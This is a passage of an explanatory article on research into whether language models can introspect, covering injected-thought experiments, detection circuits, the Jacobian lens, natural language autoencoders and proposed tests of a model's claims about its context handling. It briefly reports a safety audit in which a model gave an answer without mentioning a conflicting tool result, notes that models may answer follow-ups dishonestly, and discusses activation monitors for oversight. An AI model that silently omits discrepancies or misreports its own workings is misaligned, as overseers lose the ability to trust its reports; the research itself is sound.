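In Lindsey's prompt, an interpretability researcher claims to be able to inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and tells the model that this will happen on half of the trials, each time with a thought about a specific word. The model's first reply is prefilled as "Ok." The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before that question and lasts until the end of the model's answer.

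The injected vectors stood for 50 words, including "bread", "origami" and "secrecy". Lindsey made each vector from Claude's activations, recorded just before Claude answered a request such as "Tell me about bread".

Another Claude model graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, claim a detection and only then name the right word. A reply that opened with "bread" and then reported a thought about bread failed, because the model could have based the report on the word it had already written.

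At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, or in roughly ten of the 50 trials Lindsey ran at each setting. This figure is probably slightly too high because it comes from the best of many settings. The models had no false positives in 100 trials without an injection.

In this test, a model's report of an injected thought is good evidence that there was one, but a denial is only weak evidence that there wasn't. If half the trials contain an injection, and a model reports 20% of them and never raises a false alarm, a denial lowers the probability of an injection from 50% to 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5), or about 44%.

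The replies also contained claims that the test can't check. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, Claude correctly connected it with shouting, but also called it overly intense and said it stood out unnaturally. Other replies described emotional reactions. Suppose a researcher injected "south" during the restaurant search and the model replied, "I notice a thought about the south, and it keeps nagging at me." The researcher could confirm the thought about the south, having injected it, but couldn't check whether it kept nagging at the model.

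The success rate also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

In a related experiment, Lindsey injected a vector representing a word while the models read an unrelated sentence. The models could often name the word when asked what word they were thinking about, and still repeat the sentence when asked. So the vector didn't simply act like an extra word in the sentence.

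### Detection without identification

A model that correctly reports an injected thought about bread may have recognised the concept, or it may have detected only that something was odd and then written "bread" because the injected vector made that word likely. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models detect only the oddness. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. The table gives the range of results across injection layers, counting only coherent replies.

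| Model | Claimed a detection | Also named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% |

Neither model raised a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But their wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%.

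Changes to the test affected detection and identification differently. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced the prefilled "Ok." with the injected word, Qwen's correct identification rate rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the reply, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took up to 43 words on average. The vector apparently took time to steer the model away from "apple".

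A mechanism can be content-agnostic in this sense and still respond to some concepts more than others. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B detected an injection of "trees" 97% of the time and never detected one of "monuments".

The cached-injection experiment is harder to explain with this account, because the model could partly tell the concepts apart after the injection had ended. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave lasting effects without the model recognising them.

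A separate attempt on Llama 3.1 405B produced no successes in 400 trials. With weak injections the model wrote normally and didn't mention the concept, and with strong ones it wrote nonsense. This attempt used only two concepts, a version of the model with less precise weights, and injections at layers 70 to 100. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results on the same model at layer 30, and at layer 80 the model named the right concept in only 0.7% of coherent replies. The failure therefore shows that the effect is fragile, but doesn't show that Llama lacks it.

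### Is the model only less sure of "no"?

To check for a general pull towards yes, Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, and the injections didn't produce more yeses. *Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post about tests on 14 open models, argues that this check is too weak. It compares the two answers using

z = log [P(yes) / P(no)]

If yes and no are the only possible answers, and z is the logit for yes minus the logit for no, the probability of a yes is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose an injection adds 3 to z for every question. For "Is the Earth flat?", z might rise from −10 to −7, raising the probability of a yes from 0.005% to 0.09%. For a question the model is less sure about, z might rise from −1 to 2, raising the probability from 27% to 88%. The same injection would have no visible effect on the first question but would look like introspection on the second.

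Averaged over the 14 models, injections raised z about as much for factual questions as for the question about injected thoughts, though individual models differed widely in both directions. The post's explanation is that injections push z towards zero, which makes a confident no less confident. In another test, each model had to say whether it detected a thought about oceans. The injected concept was sometimes oceans and sometimes something very different, such as masquerades. No model said yes significantly more often when the concepts matched.

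We would expect the mismatch result if detection were content-agnostic, so it counts against recognition of the concept more than against detection. Pushing z towards zero can't be the whole explanation either, because that would never raise the probability of a yes above 50%, but Gemma detected "trees" almost every time.

But general disturbance can account for some of the reported detections. Lederman and Mahowald found that at many layers Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting it said yes more often when asked about an injection in itself, so disturbance doesn't explain all of its detections, but the raw detection rate overstates how often it detects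 injections.

### Could the model be reacting to the text?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can distinguish a change in their activations from an odd prompt. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt included sentences meant to fix the model's attention on a concept, such as "You are obsessed with sushi." When Llama 3.1 70B's only options were an injected thought or no intervention, it reported injected thoughts in these trials too.

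That mistake is understandable, because neither option described what had happened. The researchers therefore added a third option, manipulation of the prompt. Llama then performed near chance and mostly chose the injected thought, while Gemma 3 27B mostly chose no intervention. Neither could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart, even though the manipulative sentence was in their context. This suggests they were detecting something unusual without locating it in their activations. They may also have handled the three-way question badly, since their answers varied with the wording.

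Singh and colleagues also examined a different kind of test, in which a model learns to predict labels based on its own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues had shown models sentences about everyday actions, some unethical, each labeled according to the activations it produced. The models could then label new sentences, which looked like evidence that they were monitoring their own activations.

In one version, the labels followed the main directions in which the activations varied. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors that represent the input words before the model processes them. This classifier usually predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, without access to the later activations. In another version, the labels came from a probe for ethical violations. When the researchers trained that probe on shuffled labels, so that it no longer tracked anything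 meaningful in the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

A model that passes such a test may just be judging the sentence. If the user in the restaurant search asks, "Did you register that I was annoyed?", the model can answer correctly by rereading "as I told you before". Singh and colleagues therefore require labels that carry little information about the input and much about the activations. No ordinary conversation can meet this requirement if it is taken literally, because the text and the weights together determine the activations. A workable version would require only that an observer could not get the answer from the text without running the model.

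The classifier result doesn't apply to injected thoughts, because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues accept that success in the original test requires access to something an outside reader lacks. But they object that a model uses its activations in every task, including classifying a film review as positive, which nobody calls introspection. They want evidence of a separate process that monitors the one performing the task.

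### Reports that bypass the state

An intervention can produce both a state in a model and an accurate report of that state, without the state causing the report. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this causal bypassing in an argument that Macar and colleagues summarise. Suppose a researcher trains a model to favour cheap restaurants, and it then reports this preference. The training may have created the preference and separately made words like "cheap" more likely when the model describes itself. If so, removing the preference would leave the report unchanged.

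Morris and Plunkett consider the detection part of the injected-thought test the strongest evidence against bypassing. A vector for "bread" has no obvious direct connection to the idea of an injection, so some further process must lead the model from the disturbance to answering "yes." Naming the concept is weaker evidence because the vector itself makes the word "bread" likely. Detection may also involve bypassing if the injection simply weakens the model's default tendency to answer "no."

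### How an injection becomes a "yes"

Macar and colleagues traced the path inside Gemma 3 27B. They broke activations down into features and looked for the ones that link an injection to the answer. The path they found has these steps:

1. Without an injection, "gate" features in the later layers are active and push the model towards "No".
2. An injection activates many "evidence carrier" features in the layers soon after it. Some relate to the concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is "granite", and others are more general.
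3. The evidence carriers suppress the gates.
4. With the gates suppressed, the push towards "No" weakens and the model can report a detection.

When the researchers returned the leading gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed activity into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect one in up to 25.1% of those runs. The gates therefore help cause the answer, though other parts of the model also contribute.

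The researchers also tested whether the vectors for some concepts just happen to point in a direction that means "yes". If so, subtracting one concept's vector from another's might trigger a detection, but the reverse subtraction should not. For 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts, both subtractions triggered a detection, so the model responds to disturbances in several directions, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

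This is good evidence against a simple bias towards answering yes, but weaker evidence of self-monitoring, because many of the gates also respond to ordinary negative answers in text. Singh and colleagues consider the circuit compatible with general anomaly detection.

Late in training, the models began to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. Before chat training, Gemma claimed a detection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was an injection. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the difference appeared with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In a smaller experiment with this method, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false alarm rate. After training on the preferred replies alone, the detection rate was 13.5 points below the false alarm rate.

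Training can also hide the ability. Removing a direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single vector trained to encourage correct reports raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in the vector's training, with no false alarms. So a low score on the standard test doesn't establish how much a model could report.

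### Asking where the injection was

Newer studies avoid the yes/no question by asking where an injection happened. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave small models ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and read only the first token of the answer. Guessing at random among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

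| Model | Correct position | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

The researchers used only concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, so the scores would be lower for an arbitrary concept. But accuracy fell below chance when they injected random vectors of the same size, and it stayed low when they wrote the concept into the text without injecting it. So neither the size of the injected vector nor the meaning of the word explains the scores on its own.

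Zou and colleagues found 32 attention heads that together influence whether the model reports any position, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer that help choose the position. They copied the output of the 32 heads from a run with an injection at one word, and the output of the router heads from a run with an injection at another. The models' answers matched the injection site from the router heads' run in 38–40% of trials and the site from the other run in only 3–5%.

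They call the group of 32 "gate heads". Macar and colleagues also found gates, but those were in the multilayer perceptrons, and switching off whole attention layers had little effect on detection in their experiments. The two tasks are different enough that both accounts could be right.

Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it. They count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report depends on the change through an internal route and doesn't merely translate it into words. This is partly a dispute about what to call introspection. Under either definition, these models can report that a disturbance occurred and roughly where.

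Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how hard it is to make such a report. They injected vectors four times the size of a typical activation into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence had changed. They also trained a linear probe to find the sentence from the activations at the reply position. Guessing at random would be right 11.1% of the time.

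| Stage of training | Injection layer | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, the information was present at the reply position, but the model couldn't report it. Even before any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, so the architecture alone spreads a trace of the injection to later tokens. The model therefore had to learn to report a signal that was already easy to read. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success on this task need not extend to other facts about a model's computation. They also didn't test whether the model's answer relies on the same signal as the probe.

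### When a decision and its description share a cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied something closer to what a user wants to know, which is what mattered in a decision. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes, and the model learned to choose the option with the higher score

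U(x) = Σ_i p_i · (x_i − min_i) / (max_i − min_i)

where p_i is the weight of attribute i and the fraction places its value on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose Ana's weights are −100 for price and 50 for rating, and only these two matter. A restaurant at 0.2 for price and 0.4 for rating scores −20 + 20 = 0. One at 0.6 and 0.9 scores −60 + 45 = −15, so the model should pick the cheaper place.

The model never saw the weights and received no training in describing them. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighed each attribute. After 1,000 training steps, the correlation between its choices and the hidden weights was 0.82, but the correlation between its descriptions and its choices was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Because the weights were random, common sense about washing machines can't explain the improvement.

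The researchers tested whether the accurate descriptions were grounded by making 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one described its choices accurately. They measured how much each component of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to describing, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. In the accurate models, components that mattered for one task also reproduced more of the behaviour on the other task than they did in the inaccurate models.

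This offers a way to assess a report without relying on its content, but so far it only distinguishes groups. Their scores overlapped, so a low score can't show that a particular report is ungrounded. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", meaning that it explains its choice correctly, but for reasons unrelated to how it made that choice.

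### Reporting contents and reporting mechanisms

None of these experiments tested whether a model can report how it stores or retrieves a conversation. A model that reports a thought about bread is reporting content, which is what its activations represent at a given moment. A model that says "I keep a running summary and update it" is describing a mechanism for storing and retrieving that content. The study of hidden weights comes closest to testing this kind of report, but a model could accurately describe how much price mattered without any access to how it found the price in an earlier message.

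One reason to expect reports about mechanisms to be harder is that models may pass the injection tests by detecting departures from normal processing. Looking up the word "centre" in an earlier message is normal processing, so an anomaly detector would have nothing to detect.

Attention may also leave out the information that such a report needs. An attention head adds a mixture of values to the residual stream but not the weights it used, so the reply position can receive information about the centre without a record of where it came from. The values may carry some clues, such as an item's place in a list, but it is unknown whether a model can use these to describe its own retrieval.

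Lindsey's results also give little support for a general ability that would cover both kinds of report. Claude detected injected thoughts best when they were injected about two-thirds of the way through its layers, but injection most affected whether it accepted a prefilled word as its own at a point only slightly past halfway. Lindsey thinks the most mundane explanation is that separate circuits each support one narrow ability.

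A model that always passed the injected-thought test could still leave the user's question unanswered. If asked which area it was using when it chose the second restaurant, it would correctly report the centre, but it would give the same report whether it had kept the area in a running summary or had just looked it up.

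## How to test a model's claim about its own context handling

The reply "I keep a running summary of our conversation and update it" is true only if the model has an internal state that represents the current area, uses that state to answer, and carries it from turn to turn. Researchers can test all three conditions if they can record and change the model's activations.

Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 conversations like the restaurant search. In each one, the user asks for one of four areas, switches to another, spends two turns on parking and opening hours, and finally asks for a suggestion. The researcher also writes the model's earlier turns and keeps areas and restaurant names out of them, since a mention of Casa Bruno could give the area away. If the user's current choice is the centre, a running summary predicts that:

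- a probe at the reply position can read "centre";
- blocking attention to the message that asked for the centre makes little difference, because later turns have already picked up the change;
- replacing the state at the reply position with one for the south makes the model suggest a restaurant in the south.

If the model looks up the area when it needs it, the probe should fail, blocking the message should ruin the answer, and the replacement should have little effect.

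### Getting the timing right

The result of the blocking test depends on when the block starts. In the booking dialogues, blocking every later position could also have stopped a summary from forming, so the block should apply only from the user's final message onwards. It should cover the whole message that asked for the centre, because the tokens after the word "centre" may hold a copy of it.

The size of the effect can be expressed as

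D = (a_control − a_block) / (a_control − g)

where a_block is the accuracy with the message blocked, a_control is the accuracy with an equally long message about something else blocked, and g is the accuracy of guessing. With four areas, g is 25%. If accuracy is 90% in the control and 30% with the message blocked, D is 60/65, or about 92%, so the answer depends almost entirely on that message. If accuracy only falls to 88%, D is about 3%.

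For the other two tests, the researcher should read and replace the state at the same layer, chosen in advance, before the answer has formed. In late layers, a model that looks up "centre" will already have it at the reply position, so lookup will look the same as a summary. Repeating the reading when the user has asked only about parking also helps, because a summary should still include the area, but a model that looks things up doesn't need to retrieve it.

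The replacement should use an area that appears nowhere in the conversation, so that the model can't get it by following a copied pointer to a word in the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took this precaution in their list experiments.

None of these tests checks the "and update it" part of the claim. To test it, the researcher could change the price in the model's state from cheap to expensive at the end of an early turn, leave the user's word "cheap" alone, and then have the user change only the area. A model that carries a summary forward should now combine the centre with a high price, while one that rebuilds its state from the messages should go back to cheap places.

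### Controls and outcomes

Each test needs controls, because a probe can learn a shortcut and any intervention can do general damage.

| Test | Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the area | Pairs of conversations with the same area words, where only a last remark keeps or cancels the change | A probe that picks the latest area mentioned |
| Reading the area | The same kind of probe where the model is about to write the area | A probe too weak to find the area anywhere |
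| Blocking the message | Blocking an equally long message on another subject | Damage from blocking as such |
| Replacing the state | A random vector of the same size, and a state from another conversation about the centre | An answer that changes after any disturbance |
| Replacing the state | Checking that the price range stays the same | A replacement that changes more than the area |

The results may not all point the same way.

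| Probe reads the area | Blocking the message | Putting in "south" | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Little effect | Model suggests the south | A running summary |
| No | Wrong area | Little effect | Look-up when the model needs the area |
| Yes | Wrong area | Model suggests the south | The model fetches the area early in each reply, which amounts to a rebuilt summary only if it also does so for the parking question |
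| Yes | Wrong area | Little effect | Leftover information that the model doesn't use |
| Yes | Little effect | Little effect | Several copies, so that changing one isn't enough |
| No | Little effect | Model suggests the south | A summary in a form the probe can't read |
| No | Little effect | Little effect | A copy in a later turn, or a summary at another layer |

For exact values, the booking models come closest to the second row. However, Dokme and Heck blocked the old mentions from every later position and did not replace the state at the reply position.

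Results like these can be much stronger evidence than the model's own statement. Suppose the pattern in the first row would appear in 80% of tests on models with a running summary and 10% of tests on models without one. Seeing that pattern would raise the probability that the model has a summary from 50% to about 89%. In the earlier illustration, the model's claim raised it to 51%.

### The Jacobian lens

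A probe needs a list of possible values, which many conversations don't have. Two tools that Anthropic researchers published in 2026 turn activations into words without such a list.

The Jacobian lens, introduced in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks for the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case, each entry is the amount by which one number in the final layer changes when one number in an earlier layer changes slightly. The researchers calculated these tables for 1,000 texts and averaged them:

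J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and keeps the activation's general tendency to promote a word.

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, which estimates its effect on the final layer. They then apply the model's usual final step, a normalisation followed by a matrix W_U that gives every token a score:

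lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. The logit lens does the same without J_ℓ, which makes it less reliable in earlier layers.

The lens also gives each token a direction in the activations, so researchers can swap one concept for another. To exchange "north" and "centre", they put the two directions side by side in a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺h, h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

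where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the amounts of the two directions in the activation, and σ exchanges those amounts. Suppose the directions are at right angles and have length 1, and the activation contains 1 unit of "north" and 3 of "centre". After the swap, it contains 3 of "north" and 1 of "centre", and everything else is the same.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

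The direction for "spider" might have contained some of the answer, "8". To check, the researchers compared swaps of the middle step with swaps of the answer. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier, so the model seems to have used that step before working out the answer.

### What the model can put into words

The lens can express only a small part of an activation. The researchers describe this part as a combination of token directions, typically no more than 25, and found that it never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. They compare it to the global workspace, a proposed mechanism in the brain that makes a little information available for speech and reasoning while most processing goes on unnoticed. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

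To test whether this small part affects what the model reports, the researchers split vectors for known concepts into a small piece that the lens could express, a median of 6–7% of the variation, and a large piece containing the rest. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it, and then tried to change its choice to a different item. Swapping the small piece brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the large piece did so in only 5%, and this effect disappeared when the researchers kept the swap from influencing the small piece.

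The model can use information without putting it in this form. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

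Asking a model about its context can also change the representations being measured. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and the lens showed numbers at twenty positions in the prompt. In the restaurant search, asking "Which area do I want now?" may likewise make the model represent "centre" in a form it didn't use when choosing a restaurant. The researcher should therefore take readings while the model makes the recommendation, without the direct question in the context.

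These results are also a reason to doubt the model's account of its own mechanism. If its reports draw on the part the lens can express, they may miss the attention and routine processing that found "centre" in an old message. However, the experiments show this separation only for particular facts about a text, and none of them involved asking the model how it handles its context.

A test with lists comes closer to the idea of a running summary. The model read 80 words, and the researchers counted a word as present if it was among the lens's top 25 tokens in any relevant layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any time, and usually one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list was present after a few words, including animals the model hadn't read yet, which suggests that the lens was showing the category.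 When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals soon disappeared.

A chat about area, price, parking and opening hours is more like the mixed list. A complete summary would have to keep several unrelated facts, and the researchers using the lens found room for only a few. They point out that attention can retrieve earlier representations, so the model doesn't need to keep everything in this limited space. This supports the look-up explanation, although the lists contained no changing facts and the model didn't need to remember every word.

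### Where the lens fails

The lens gives one direction to each token, so it can miss an idea that has no single-token name. It also shows concepts without the relations between them. For example, a readout of "north", "centre" and "restaurant" doesn't show which area is current, and a summary must record that. The pairs of conversations in the table of controls would help here too, since a useful readout should change when the user cancels the switch.

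The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and some make no sense even in later layers. Swaps also fail often. When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another and then asked for related facts, such as the new country's capital and language, 76 of 192 swaps gave the right answer. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, and failures were concentrated where the lens had only weakly detected the original concept. So a failed swap from "centre" to "south" would be poor evidence against a summary unless the lens had strongly detected "centre".

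Some of the noise comes from the averaging. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version called the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weighting mostly discards groups that produce poor readouts. The new lens more reliably revealed the middle steps in a model's reasoning, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

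### Natural language autoencoders

The other tool produces whole paragraphs. In May, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of a model to pass an activation through text. It works as follows:

1. The researchers record an activation h from one layer of the original model.
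2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a token and writes a description, z.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

The training reduces the average squared error

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

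where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. To report the quality of a reconstruction, the researchers use

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions captured much of the variation in the activations, but by no means all of it.

The reconstruction error could be low even if the text made no sense, because the verbalizer could use a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

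They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed the "grab it" couplet, the descriptions suggested that it too was planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

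In one case from a safety audit, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum and asked it to use a code tool, which researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result. A separate method, which traces the influence of features, showed that the model attended to both numbers, but more strongly to its own.

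A user has a similar question about the restaurant search, which of two conflicting items a reply used. The descriptions provided an explanation worth testing, and the separate method was used to test it.

### False statements in the descriptions

Descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has read. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training. Statements were more often true if they were about the general theme rather than specific details, or if they recurred across several tokens.

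Researchers can try to identify false statements by deleting each statement and checking how much worse the reconstruction gets. On average, deleting true statements worsened it more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to tell whether a particular statement was false.

In the restaurant search, a description might correctly say that the user is changing a dinner plan but get the area wrong, which is the detail the researcher needs. Reading several nearby tokens would help, but repetition wouldn't be proof. The word "north" could recur because the model still represents the old request, even if it no longer uses that request.

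The verbalizer's descriptions may also read like summaries because of how it was trained. Before the main training, the researchers taught it to turn activations into summaries of the preceding text, because without this step its output was nonsense. A description that reads like a summary can suggest that the activation contains information about the conversation, but it isn't evidence that the model itself organises that information as a summary.

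### A decoder is not the model describing itself

The verbalizer's text is separate from the model's own account, although the verbalizer starts as a copy of the original model. By the time it can describe activations, it has different weights and a different task. It receives one activation from the conversation, while the original model receives the whole text and any question the user asks. The verbalizer's text can be wrong when the model has made no mistake, and the model can give a false account of itself when the verbalizer's description is right.

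Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see advantages in this separation. A model answering a follow-up question can reread the conversation and draw new conclusions, and it may answer dishonestly. The verbalizer has less information, and its training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. But that reward doesn't guarantee honesty or accuracy, as the false statements show.

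The shared starting point also means the two accounts aren't fully independent. In one audit of a model that had learned about a fictional Oxford study, the verbalizer sometimes named the study. The study wasn't in the verbalizer's training data, so the knowledge had come from the model. This helped the audit, but it also shows that a verbalizer's descriptions can draw on knowledge in its own weights. If a model and its verbalizer both describe a running summary, they may be repeating the same learned idea.

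Some decoders answer specific questions about an activation, such as whether the user is annoyed, so leading questions become a problem again. When the researchers trained such decoders, rewording a question could raise or lower their scores by about 10%, and the decoders sometimes gave confident answers with no basis in the conversation.

Even a correct description identifies only content, as do the model's own reports of injected thoughts. A researcher could use the description to decide where to look, but would then need the blocking and replacement tests to determine whether the model is using a summary or looking up the earlier text.

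### Training models to describe themselves

Researchers can measure what happens inside a model and train the model to report it, instead of building a separate decoder. Belinda Li, a researcher at MIT, proposes this approach in *Introspective Interpretability* and sets three requirements. A model's description must match its behaviour or internal mechanism. Changing one should change the other. And the model should describe itself better than another model could with the same training, computing resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

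The last requirement, privileged access, distinguishes self-knowledge from good guessing. If another model can read the restaurant conversation and predict equally well which messages affected the answer, the first model's report isn't evidence of special access to its own workings.

Li and colleagues trained models to explain their own computations, using results from interpretability experiments as the correct answers. Possible questions include which words in a text affected the output, what a feature represents, and what would happen if a researcher changed an activation. According to Li, a model explained its own computations better than other models explained them on three types of question, especially when there was little training data. Li expects this advantage to extend to other types, but acknowledges that researchers still have to test how far it extends.

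Introspection adapters apply a similar idea to behaviour that a model has learned in training. An adapter is a small set of additional weights. Researchers make many versions of a model, train a different known behaviour into each one, and train a single adapter that gets each version to describe its behaviour. They can then attach the adapter to a version whose behaviour they don't know. Describing a trained behaviour is a different task from describing how a model finds "centre" in a conversation, so success with an adapter would not validate a claim about a running summary.

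A researcher could apply Li's approach to the restaurant search by measuring the effect of blocking each message and training the model to report the results. But many of the results would be easy to guess, such as that the message containing "centre" affected a recommendation in the centre. Li gives a similar warning about "Paris is the capital of", where "Paris" and "capital" clearly matter more than "the". The useful training examples are the surprising ones, such as when an old message caused a wrong recommendation in one conversation but something else caused the same mistake in another.

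Training a model to describe a mechanism can also change that mechanism, so the original measurements may become out of date. Li considers some of this influence desirable, because a model that learns to say it ignores irrelevant suggestions might start ignoring them. In Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens, for example, researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. Its dishonesty score on uninterrupted tasks fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for 176 related words from its activations raised the score to 0.22.

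Training a model to describe its own context handling may make it more honest, but it also makes it harder to find out whether the original model kept a running summary. Teaching the model to say it keeps one might cause it to start. Researchers would have to repeat the measurements after training and keep the results for the two models separate.

When a model has been trained to describe its context handling, researchers should test its descriptions on new conversations and on kinds of question absent from the training data. They should compare the descriptions with those of another model that had the same training, and with those of a version trained on shuffled measurements. Most importantly, they should change the mechanism without changing the text. If blocking a message forces the model to rely on another source, a report grounded in the mechanism should change accordingly. If the report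 is still "I keep a running summary", training has taught the model a better-informed stock answer.

### What Anthropic wants from these tools

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading its output may reveal less about what it is doing.

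Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly. The team also investigates cases where Claude behaved badly. These often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted or what in the context drove its decision.

The update sets priorities and doesn't measure how accurate these tools are. A monitor that flags suspicious cases for investigation can be useful even if it raises some false alarms. Deciding whether a particular model keeps a running summary requires more accuracy, because one wrong detail in a readout could reverse the conclusion. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move from full explanations to practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, so the change isn't unique to Anthropic.

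### Who can run the tests

Anyone with enough computing power can run these tests on an open model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished autoencoders for several open models, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey released code for the J++ lens and a public demo on a version of Qwen. Researchers without their own interpretability tools can therefore start by looking at readouts in a browser, but they need to run the model to block attention or replace states.

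The ordinary developer interfaces for closed models such as Claude and GPT return text but not activations. Anthropic's researchers can run tests on Claude that use its activations, but outsiders can't repeat them on the same model. Outsiders can run the tests on an open model and check whether it behaves like the closed one, but similar answers can come from different mechanisms, so this doesn't establish how the closed model works.

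Outsiders can still edit the conversation history and compare the replies. Deleting the user's request for the centre would show whether the answer depends on it. But it wouldn't show whether the model used a summary or looked the request up, because the model recomputes everything from the edited text, which would contain no request to look up or summarise.
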